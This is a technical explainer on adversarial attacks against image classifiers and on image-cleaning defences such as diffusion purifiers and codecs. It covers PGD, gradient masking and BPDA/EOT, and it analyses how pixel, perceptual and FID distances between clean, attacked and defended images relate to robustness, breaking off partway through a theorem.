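# Measuring distances between clean, adversarial and defended images to explain adversarial defences

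## Attacks, image-cleaning defences and gradient masking

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes an image classifier (a neural network that assigns labels to pictures) give the wrong label. To a person, it usually looks the same as the original. Some defences clean the picture before it reaches the classifier, for instance by compressing it or passing it through a generative model, to try to remove the harmful change. When such a defence withstands an attack, researchers often try to explain why by measuring the distances between the original, attacked and cleaned pictures. But an attack can fail even when the defence has removed nothing, because the defence may only have disrupted the information that guides the attacker's search.

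### Adversarial images, the budget and PGD

In this section, x is the clean image, y is its correct label and x′ is the adversarial image. The attacker has a budget ε, which usually limits how far any pixel value can move up or down. Papers write this budget on different scales, so ε = 8 for pixel values from 0 to 255 is the same as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, for values from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a small change to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. They started with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can raise the total by ε·m·n by increasing each value by ε where its weight is positive and decreasing it by ε where its weight is negative. Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A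 colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 4/255 the total rises by about 2,361m, although no value moves by more than 1.6% of its range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, so the harm depends on the direction of a perturbation as well as its length.

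The attacker finds a harmful direction using the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. The attacker uses this gradient to adjust the image. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the network's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, changing each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.

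Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

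xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its value in the clean image.

Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. This share depends on the attack used. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues tested a network that they had trained on adversarial images. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the budget fixed at ε = 8, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

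Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD finds close to the worst adversarial examples. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their reasoning assumes that following the gradients leads to points with high loss.

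### The pipeline and its four images

An image-cleaning defence g processes the input before the classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). The attacker still alters the input to g. The budget limits that alteration, but there is no limit on how much the output of g can change. This setup produces four images.

| Symbol | Name | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| x | clean image | the original, also called the ground-truth image |
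| x′ | adversarial image | the clean image plus a perturbation within the budget |
| g(x) | defended clean image | the output of the defence for the clean image; some authors call it the anchor point |
| g(x′) | defended image | the output of the defence for the adversarial image; a "purified" image if g is a purifier |

The defended clean image belongs in the list because a defence alters pictures that nobody has attacked, too.

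A diffusion purifier builds g from a diffusion model, a generative network that makes images by removing noise in small steps. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), adds a chosen amount of random noise to the input image, then runs the denoising steps to recover a natural-looking image. The noise must be strong enough to overwhelm the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the content that determines the label.

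A lossy image codec such as JPEG stores a picture in fewer bits by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and the defender hopes that this also removes the perturbation. Learned codecs do this with an encoder network and a decoder network. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested several learned codecs as defences and pointed out the drawback that compression can leave artefacts unlike anything in the classifier's training images.

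### What the attacker knows

Räber and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge for this pipeline. A black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists and uses only the classifier's outputs or gradients. A grey-box attacker knows about the defence and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. A white-box attacker has full access to the defence and the classifier, including their gradients.

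The meaning of "black-box" varies between sources. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves the term for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, who can at most send queries and read the answers. Räber and colleagues also apply it to an attacker who has the classifier's gradients but doesn't know about the defence, which would be closer to grey-box under NIST's definitions. Anyone comparing two robust accuracies has to check which meaning each paper uses.

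An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attack should be designed after the defender has fixed every detail, and that only the stated limits on the attacker, such as the budget, should restrict it. They also reject artificial limits on computing power: if adversarial images take ten seconds to find for one defence and one second for another, the first is no more robust. A defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack refutes the defence.

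### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) placed many proposed defences in this category and showed how to bypass them. The attacker trains a substitute model with intact gradients, builds adversarial images on it and sends them to the real target. Hardening the target only against small perturbations (ε = 0.15) left adversarial images in place, and the target misclassified up to 71.25% of those the attacker sent. Hardening it against larger perturbations (ε = 0.3) stopped the attack.

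Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of masking that follow from the way a defence is built, and call them obfuscated gradients.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative or because the calculation is numerically unstable. For example, JPEG compression rounds numbers. A rounding function is flat between jumps, so its gradient there is zero, even when a slightly larger change to the input would alter the output.

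*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices at test time. These choices differ from run to run, so a gradient computed in one run reflects only that run's choices.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise in long chains of computation, such as a purifier that applies a network over and over. The gradient through the chain is a product of the derivatives of its steps. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. Long chains also use a lot of memory. An ordinary gradient calculation through DiffPure needs memory in proportion to the number of denoising steps, so Nie and colleagues used a method that recomputes intermediate results by solving a second equation.

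Masking leaves traces, and Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial images that gradient steps missed.
- A much larger budget does not bring the attacker more success.
- An attacker with no budget limit at all still fails on some images, although anyone free to change a picture completely should always succeed.

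They warn that the list may not catch every case, so a defence that shows none of these signs could still be masking.

### BPDA and EOT

Each form of masking has its own remedy. For shattered gradients Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which traces the output's sensitivity back to the pixels. BPDA runs the real defence g forwards and puts a smoother substitute in its place on the way back. Since a cleaning defence returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

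∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), taken at z = g(x)

The attacker cleans the picture, works out which change to the *cleaned* picture would most increase the classifier's error, and applies that change to the input. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but over many steps the approximation is often good enough. Using the real defence on the forward pass is essential. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, an early purifier, the attack was completely ineffective.

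A substitute that imitates the defence more closely can strengthen an attack. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, to imitate each codec and took gradients through the imitation. One learned codec, Hyperprior, kept its accuracy against white-box PGD but lost nearly all of it to this attack.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defences that use randomness. The attacker runs the defence many times on the same picture, computes a gradient each time and follows the average. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so following it increases the average loss under the defence. If the defence is also non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

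Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable to deal with vanishing and exploding gradients. The attacker searches only among images that g would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need a gradient through g. For PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead.

### The defences of 2018 and their record

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, all with claims or evidence of robustness against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, each under the rules set in the defence's own paper.

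| Defence | How it works | Form of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | JPEG, cropping, rebuilding the image from clean patches | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off neurons at random | stochastic | 0% |
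| Random resizing and padding | rescales and pads the input at random | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image to a more probable one nearby | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with the closest output of a generator | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD images | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on images made for an earlier model | none | 15% |

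The rows come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Several of the seven are image-cleaning defences like those described above, and their designers had sometimes treated a difficult gradient as protection. For random resizing and padding, the designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced that to zero.

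Dhillon and Carlini (2020) later corrected the result for stochastic activation pruning. Their *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* reported that the 2018 re-implementation had weakened the defence by leaving out a step, averaging the output over many runs. Against the correct version, fewer than half of the original attack's attempts to force a chosen wrong label succeeded, even after more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial images built on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which is the second sign on the list above. Dhillon and Carlini then ran the pruned network forwards and took gradients through the unpruned one, and accuracy fell to 0.1% with the same budget. If this BPDA attack had failed, the result would have been less conclusive, because they caution that BPDA often performs worse than the ordinary gradient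 unless the attacker applies it carefully.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

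There are therefore two possible explanations when an image-cleaning defence survives a strong attack. The defended image g(x′) may no longer contain anything that misleads the classifier, and other perturbations within the budget may also fail. Alternatively, harmful perturbations may still pass through g, but the attacker missed them by following poor gradients. Robust accuracy is high in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

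## How the distances are defined and what they add up to

Robust accuracy depends only on the pipeline's final labels. A distance compares the images themselves, so it can change even when the label doesn't. Papers on image-cleaning defences use several distances. Some are the same quantity in different units, while others measure different things.

### Pixel-by-pixel distances

A digital image is a list of N numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Let eᵢ be the difference between the i-th numbers of two images. Four common distance measures use only these differences.

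| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) | straight-line distance, treating each image as a point in N dimensions |
| ℓ∞ distance | the largest eᵢ, ignoring its sign | the biggest change to any single value |
| mean squared error (MSE) | (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N | average squared change per value |
| peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE) | MSE on a decibel scale, where L is the range of pixel values (1 or 255) |

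The attacker's budget ε is usually a limit on the ℓ∞ distance. PSNR runs the other way from the rest and rises as two images get closer. The conversions are:

ℓ2 = √(N · MSE)

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(L · √N / ℓ2)

ℓ∞ ≤ ℓ2 ≤ √N · ℓ∞

For images of one size and one pixel range, ℓ2, MSE and PSNR can therefore each be computed from the others, and halving the ℓ2 distance adds about 6 decibels to the PSNR. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, note that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different ranges but otherwise adds nothing to MSE. The ℓ∞ distance can't be computed from these measures. It equals the ℓ2 distance when only one value changes, and is √N times smaller when every value changes by the same amount.

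The conversions also help check published figures. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, list a PGD image from CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.25 from its original. With N = 3,072 and L = 1, that converts to an MSE of 0.0016 and a PSNR of 27.8 decibels. Their figure of 27.7 for a variant of PSNR that also counts block artefacts is consistent with this, but their MSE of 0.02 is roughly ten times too large, so the two columns can't be on the same scale.

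The conversions hold for a single pair of images but can fail for averages over several pairs. If two pairs have ℓ2 distances of 0 and 2, the average distance is 1, but converting their average MSE back to an ℓ2 distance gives 1.41.

### What pixel distances ignore

Wang and Bovik applied six distortions to a photograph of Einstein, each with an MSE between 306 and 313 on the 0–255 scale. Making the picture slightly brighter did little harm, while blurring, noise and heavy JPEG compression visibly spoiled it. They attribute this to the fact that every ℓp distance (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) ignores which pixels are neighbours and whether each difference is positive or negative. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way therefore doesn't change the distance. Adding a constant to every pixel gave an MSE of 400, and so did adding the same constant with random signs, although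 the two results looked drastically different.

Small movements cause the opposite problem. Liu and Wei (2025) point out in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance although a person sees the same picture. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge moves by one pixel. A column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, changes from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. An attacker limited to changing each value by 8/255 can produce an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74 in an image of that size, which is often enough to change the label.

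Similar distances do not imply similar effects on a defence, either. Puccetti and colleagues applied twelve attacks in 222 configurations to 100 CIFAR-10 images, for each of two classifiers, and measured every result with twelve distance and quality measures. They hoped to sort the attacks into groups, so that one attack from each group would be enough to test a defence. A few attacks with nearly identical mathematics clustered together, but many fitted no group, and the researchers advised against reducing the set of attacks on this basis.

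### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches from the same place in two images. For patches a and b, let μ be the mean of the pixel values, σ their standard deviation and σ_ab their covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Then

SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)] · [(2σ_a σ_b + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)] · [(σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_a σ_b + C₃)]

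The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and the small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for a whole image is usually the average over all patches. It is 1 for identical images and falls as they become less similar.

On the Einstein photographs, SSIM separated distortions that MSE could not, scoring the brighter version 0.987 and both the noisy and compressed versions about 0.58. But it fell to about 0.40 when Wang and Bovik shifted the picture slightly sideways, which barely affected its visible quality. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) adds that colour differences hardly affect the score, and that the score can be low for two images that look alike unless the viewer zooms in.

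Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares images inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both images through a network trained for another task, typically classification, and record the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes) at several layers. At each position in a layer they scale the list of activations to length 1. They then subtract one image's list from the other's, weight the differences and square them:

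LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) · Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_a − ŷ_b) ‖²

The index l runs over the layers, h and w index the H_l by W_l positions in a layer, and ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the scaled activations at that position. The operator ⊙ multiplies each difference by its own weight from w_l. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements about which of two distorted patches was closer to the original.

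Averaged over their tests, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Distances from three classification networks, before any fitting, matched people's judgements 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for ℓ2 and 63.1% for SSIM. The best network's score was about halfway between ℓ2's and the rate at which people agreed with one another. Räber and colleagues still count LPIPS among the measures that correlate poorly with human perception. On adversarial images, LPIPS may also rise because of a perturbation that people can't see, since it uses the activations of the same kind of network that the attacker is trying to disturb.

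### FID: a distance between sets of images

All the measures so far compare one image with another. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for judging image generators, compares two whole collections. A network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 features. For each collection the researcher computes the mean of the features, m, and their covariance matrix, S, which records how the features vary together. As Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives it, the formula is

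FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( S₁ + S₂ − 2 (S₁^½ S₂ S₁^½)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term grows when the average features differ and the second when their spread differs. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to images.

FID ignores which output belongs to which input. If a defence turned every cat into a realistic dog and every dog into a realistic cat, and there were equal numbers of both, its FID could be close to zero even though every label would be wrong. Räber and colleagues therefore separate *distortion*, the average distance between each image and its own reconstruction, from *realism*, which depends on how closely the collection of reconstructions resembles natural images. FID is a common proxy for realism.

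FID compares collections of images using only means and covariances. *FLD+* (2024) describes a bell-shaped distribution and a mixture of four such distributions with the same overall mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. The number of images also affects the result. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), the estimated FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10 was about 8.1 with 10,000 images and still falling towards zero. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked distributions in the wrong order. Wu lists sensitivity to resizing and JPEG compression as another weakness, and in extreme cases further degrading the images improves the score. Image-cleaning defences routinely resize and compress images, so part of a change in FID may come from those steps.

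### The six distances among the four images

Four images make six pairs. Here d can be any distance between two images.

| Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| d(x, x′) | the size of the attack |
| d(x′, g(x′)) | how far the defence moves the adversarial image |
| d(x, g(x′)) | the total error in the picture that reaches the classifier |
| d(x, g(x)) | the size of the reconstruction error, the change the defence makes to an unattacked image |
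| d(g(x), g(x′)) | the size of the surviving perturbation, the part of the attack's effect left after the defence |
| d(x′, g(x)) | how far the adversarial image is from the defended clean image |

A defender can measure only d(x′, g(x′)) while the defence is in use. The other five distances require the clean image, which is available only in experiments. MagNet, one of the detectors that Puccetti and colleagues tested, rebuilds the incoming image and raises an alarm if this distance between the input and the result is too large.

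A large d(x′, g(x′)) does not prove that the defence removed the attack. A defence that added the same pattern to every image would move x′ a long way, but g(x) and g(x′) would be exactly as far apart as x and x′ were.

### Splitting the total error

The total error has two parts. Adding and subtracting g(x) gives

g(x′) − x = [g(x) − x] + [g(x′) − g(x)]

The first bracket is the reconstruction error and the second is the surviving perturbation. This holds for every image and every defence, as long as g(x) is the same image in both brackets. For a randomised defence, g(x) and g(x′) should also come from the same random choices, or the second bracket will include the difference between two runs.

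Write T for the length of the total error, R for the length of the reconstruction error and S for the length of the surviving perturbation. The triangle inequality states that going from one point to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly. Applied to x, g(x) and g(x′), it gives

|R − S| ≤ T ≤ R + S

and, rearranged to isolate the surviving perturbation,

|T − R| ≤ S ≤ T + R

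If a researcher reports only T = 3, S could be 0 if the whole error comes from reconstruction, 3 if the defence leaves clean images untouched, or more than 3 if the two parts point in opposite directions and partly cancel. How much it helps to measure R as well depends on its value. With R = 0.5, S must lie between 2.5 and 3.5, but with R = 3 it could be anywhere from 0 to 6. The bounds prove that the defence shortened the perturbation only when T + R is less than d(x, x′). Otherwise the researcher has to measure S directly, which takes one more run of the defence for each image, on the clean version.

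For the ℓ2 distance there is also an exact relation:

T² = R² + S² + 2 r·s

r and s are the two brackets above, and r·s is the sum of the products of their matching values. If r·s is zero, the squares add up. Wang and Bovik show that the MSEs of successive distortions also add up when the distortions are independent and average to zero. These conditions are not guaranteed for a defence, because it produces both parts from nearly the same picture.

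The bounds hold for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not for every measure above. MSE breaks the triangle inequality because it squares the differences. If one value rises by 1 and then by 1 again, the squared changes add up to 2, but the square of the total change is 4. A reader can convert MSE or PSNR back to ℓ2 and apply the bounds to the result. LPIPS and FID are also built from squares, and SSIM is a similarity score, so none of the three can replace T, R or S in the bounds.

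A second split goes through the adversarial image instead:

|d(x′, g(x′)) − d(x, x′)| ≤ d(x, g(x′)) ≤ d(x′, g(x′)) + d(x, x′)

If a defence changes an image much more than the attack did, as Liu and Wei found for diffusion purifiers, the total error mostly measures the change made by the defence.

### An invented example with four pixels

The following numbers are invented. The clean image has four grey pixels, all 0.50. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.04 and produces x′ = (0.54, 0.46, 0.54, 0.46), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.08. The classifier computes the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, and its label is correct if the result lies between −0.10 and 0.10. The clean image scores 0 and the undefended adversarial image scores 0.16, so the attack succeeds.

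| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| output for the clean image, g(x) | (0.54, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.46, 0.54, 0.46, 0.54) |
| output for the adversarial image, g(x′) | (0.54, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46, 0.54, 0.46) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| reconstruction error, R | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| surviving perturbation, S | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| total error, T | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
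| score of g(x) | 0 (correct) | 0 (correct) | −0.16 (wrong) |
| score of g(x′) | 0 (correct) | 0.16 (wrong) | 0 (correct) |

Defences A and B have the same total error, MSE, PSNR and ℓ∞ distance from the clean image (0.04). Yet A removes the attack completely and changes the picture in a way that the classifier ignores, while B does nothing. Every pixel-by-pixel distance between x and g(x′) is the same for both defences, but d(g(x), g(x′)) differs.

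Defence C subtracts the attacker's pattern from every image. This turns the adversarial image back into the clean one exactly, but ruins the clean image when the defence is applied to it. The total error is zero because the perturbation, which remains in full, happens to cancel the reconstruction error. A real defence is unlikely to behave like C, but the case shows that a total error of zero does not establish that a defence shrinks perturbations.

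### How large the numbers should be

Whether an ℓ2 distance of 1 or 3 is large depends on the size of the image and the budget ε. If every value changes by the full ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε · √N, where N is the number of values in the image. If each value instead changes by a random amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, the average squared change is ε²/3 and the distance is about ε · √(N/3). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 values, and a 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528. The distances below are for the two budgets that Liu and Wei use, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 and ignoring clipping at black or white.

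| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| longest possible perturbation (ℓ2) | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| uniform random noise (ℓ2) | 1.00 | 3.51 |
| MSE of the longest perturbation | 0.00098 | 0.00025 |
| PSNR of the longest perturbation | 30.1 decibels | 36.1 decibels |

Liu and Wei measured a distance of 1.004 for uniform noise around CIFAR-10 images, which agrees with the calculation. Their PGD images were 1.08 to 1.15 from the originals, or 62% to 66% of the maximum distance, so PGD didn't change every pixel value by the full amount allowed.

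The ImageNet attacker may change each value by only half as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker, but the longest possible perturbation is 3.5 times as long. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, which multiplies the length by 7, and the smaller budget halves it. An ℓ2 distance of 3 would be impossible for the CIFAR-10 attack, but on ImageNet it would be less than the distance uniform noise produces. Resizing also affects the comparison, because the same average change per value gives an ℓ2 distance 14% longer at 256 by 256 pixels than at 224 by 224.

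The pixel scale has a similar effect. On the 0–255 scale, the CIFAR-10 maximum of 1.74 becomes 443. On a scale from −1 to 1, it becomes 3.48 and the MSE is four times as large. Some classifiers take inputs with each colour divided by its standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25 for every colour, every length grows fourfold. If the colours have different deviations, no single factor converts the results back.

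To compare distances from two papers, a reader needs to know the image size, the pixel scale and where in the pipeline each researcher measured the distance. MSE removes the effect of image size, and PSNR removes both that effect and the effect of rescaling the pixel range. Dividing one length by another from the same image also removes both effects. The contraction rate does this by dividing the length of the surviving perturbation by that of the original.

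## What distance from the clean image says about the label

A small distance from the clean image to the defended one, d(x, g(x′)), does not guarantee that the classifier will label the defended image correctly. The adversarial image is also very close to the clean one, and the classifier gets it wrong. The distance is a natural way to judge an image-cleaning defence because the classifier labels most clean images correctly, and so might be expected to do the same for images close to them.

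### The direction of the residue

Suppose a linear classifier takes images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Half of its weights are +1 and half are −1, and it picks one of two labels depending on whether the weighted sum is above or below zero. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε = 8/255 shifts every value by that amount in the harmful direction, which changes the sum by 3,072 · 8/255, or about 96.

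Suppose a defence removes seven eighths of this perturbation and changes nothing else. Each value then differs from the clean image by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The ℓ2 distance to the clean image falls to 0.217, and the PSNR rises from 30.1 to 48.1 decibels. But every remaining change pushes the score in the harmful direction, so together they move it by 3,072/255, or about 12.

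If each value instead changes by 1/255 with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change in the score is √3,072/255, or about 0.2. The two residues have the same ℓ2 distance, ℓ∞ distance, MSE and PSNR, yet one moves the score 55 times as far as the other. For any linear classifier,

change in score = ‖w‖ · ‖r‖ · cos θ

where w is the list of weights, r is the residue and θ is the angle between them. A distance measures ‖r‖ and leaves out the angle.

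Whether a change of 12 alters the label depends on how far the clean score is from zero. If the pixel values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the clean scores would have a standard deviation of 16. The shares below are only illustrative, because they follow from that assumption and real photographs don't satisfy it.

| Change to the clean image | ℓ2 length | Typical change in score | Labels that flip |
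|---|---|---|---|
| full attack, 8/255 per value | 1.74 | 96 | practically all |
| harmful residue, 1/255 per value | 0.217 | 12 | 55% |
| random signs, 1/255 per value | 0.217 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| random signs, 17/255 per value | 3.70 | 3.7 | 7% |

The change in the last row is 17 times as long as the harmful residue and flips far fewer labels.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, applied this kind of reasoning to purifiers. They showed that, on a linear model, the effect of a perturbation shrinks only in proportion to its size. If an attack changes each value by 16 steps and the purifier leaves a change of 1 step, a sixteenth of the effect remains. They also found that weakening a perturbation everywhere and deleting it from part of the image reduce its expected effect equally.

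That second result gives another reason to distrust the ℓ2 distance. In the example above, the defence could have left the full 8/255 on one eighth of the values and cleaned the rest perfectly. The score would still move by 12, but the residue's ℓ2 length would be 0.615 instead of 0.217. Two harmful residues with the same effect on the score can therefore differ in length by a factor of almost three.

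They concluded that a purifier has to remove all of the perturbation. This doesn't follow from the algebra, because a sixteenth of the effect won't change the label of an image whose score is far enough from the boundary. They also derived their conclusion rather than measuring what purifiers leave behind. They tested their own purifier, which hides patches of the image and rebuilds them from the rest, only against attackers who didn't know about it.

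### Residues that grow inside a network

An earlier experiment measured what happens to a residue in a deep network. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained two networks to remove adversarial perturbations from ImageNet pictures by bringing each output close to the clean image, pixel by pixel. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and loses fine detail. The other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry that detail past the narrow layer.

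They attacked an Inception v3 classifier and passed the adversarial images through each denoiser. The ℓ1 distances below are absolute differences from the clean image, averaged over the pixels, so the values are small. The budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Denoiser | Distance, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Distance, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
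| U-Net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |

With the larger budget, the U-Net cut the distance from the clean image by more than 60%, but accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy more than tripled with the smaller budget, even though the autoencoder doubled the distance.

The U-Net shortened the perturbation rather than just replacing it with its own reconstruction error, but the classifier still made as many mistakes as before. On clean images, the U-Net's output was 0.0150 from the input. By the triangle inequality, the perturbation left after denoising at ε = 16 was on average at most 0.0164 + 0.0150 = 0.0314, which is 72% of the original 0.0437.

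To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the residue through the classifier. At each layer l they computed

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) is the layer's output for the clean image and x_p is a changed version of that image. They averaged the result over 30 adversarial images. At the pixels, the denoised images were much closer to the clean ones than the adversarial images were. The gap narrowed from layer to layer, and near the output the denoised images were almost as far from the clean ones as the adversarial images. Random noise did not grow in this way. They called this the error amplification effect. Thirty images is a small sample, but the pattern is what the linear example predicts if the residue still points in a harmful direction.

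The U-Net did better on adversarial images made for a different classifier, Inception v4. At ε = 16 it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%, while the autoencoder raised it to 48.8%. In that test, the denoiser whose output was closer to the clean image was also more accurate. This is probably because perturbations made for another network line up less well with the tested classifier's weights, so the small part left after denoising does less damage.

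Liao and colleagues then kept the U-Net but trained it to minimise the distance between the classifier's final scores for the denoised and clean images, instead of the distance between their pixels. They called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser. At ε = 16, accuracy rose to 69.2%, although the denoised images had more pixel noise than the adversarial images. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and also added changes that pushed the classifier towards the right label.

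A version of this defence won a 2017 competition with 107 teams. But Liao and colleagues made their "white-box" images by attacking the classifier alone. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reported an attack on the denoiser and classifier together, using ordinary PGD. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could force any chosen label every time. PGD needed no BPDA or other workaround, so the defence had seemed robust because nobody had followed the gradients through it, not because those gradients were masked.

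The defence is therefore of historical interest, but the measurements on fixed images are still valid and explain why pixel distance and accuracy diverged for those images. They don't show that distance in a classifier's later layers is a better test of robustness, because a denoiser can make that distance small for the attacks it was trained on while other perturbations still fool the classifier.

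### The claim that purifiers return the clean image

Diffusion purifiers revived the idea that a defence works by restoring the original. Liu and Wei call this the "clean image attraction" hypothesis and write it as

‖g(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

If the purified image were never further from the clean image than the adversarial image is, the purifier would turn every attack into a weaker one.

They attribute the view to the DiffPure paper. Nie and colleagues described their method as adding noise and then recovering the clean image, and wrote that the purified images in a set of example faces "match the clean images". Those examples used PGD attacks with ε = 16/255 and a fairly large amount of purification noise. The hypothesis turns this remark about how the pictures looked into a claim about distance.

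Nie and colleagues also proved a theorem about the distance. With high probability,

‖g(x′) − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

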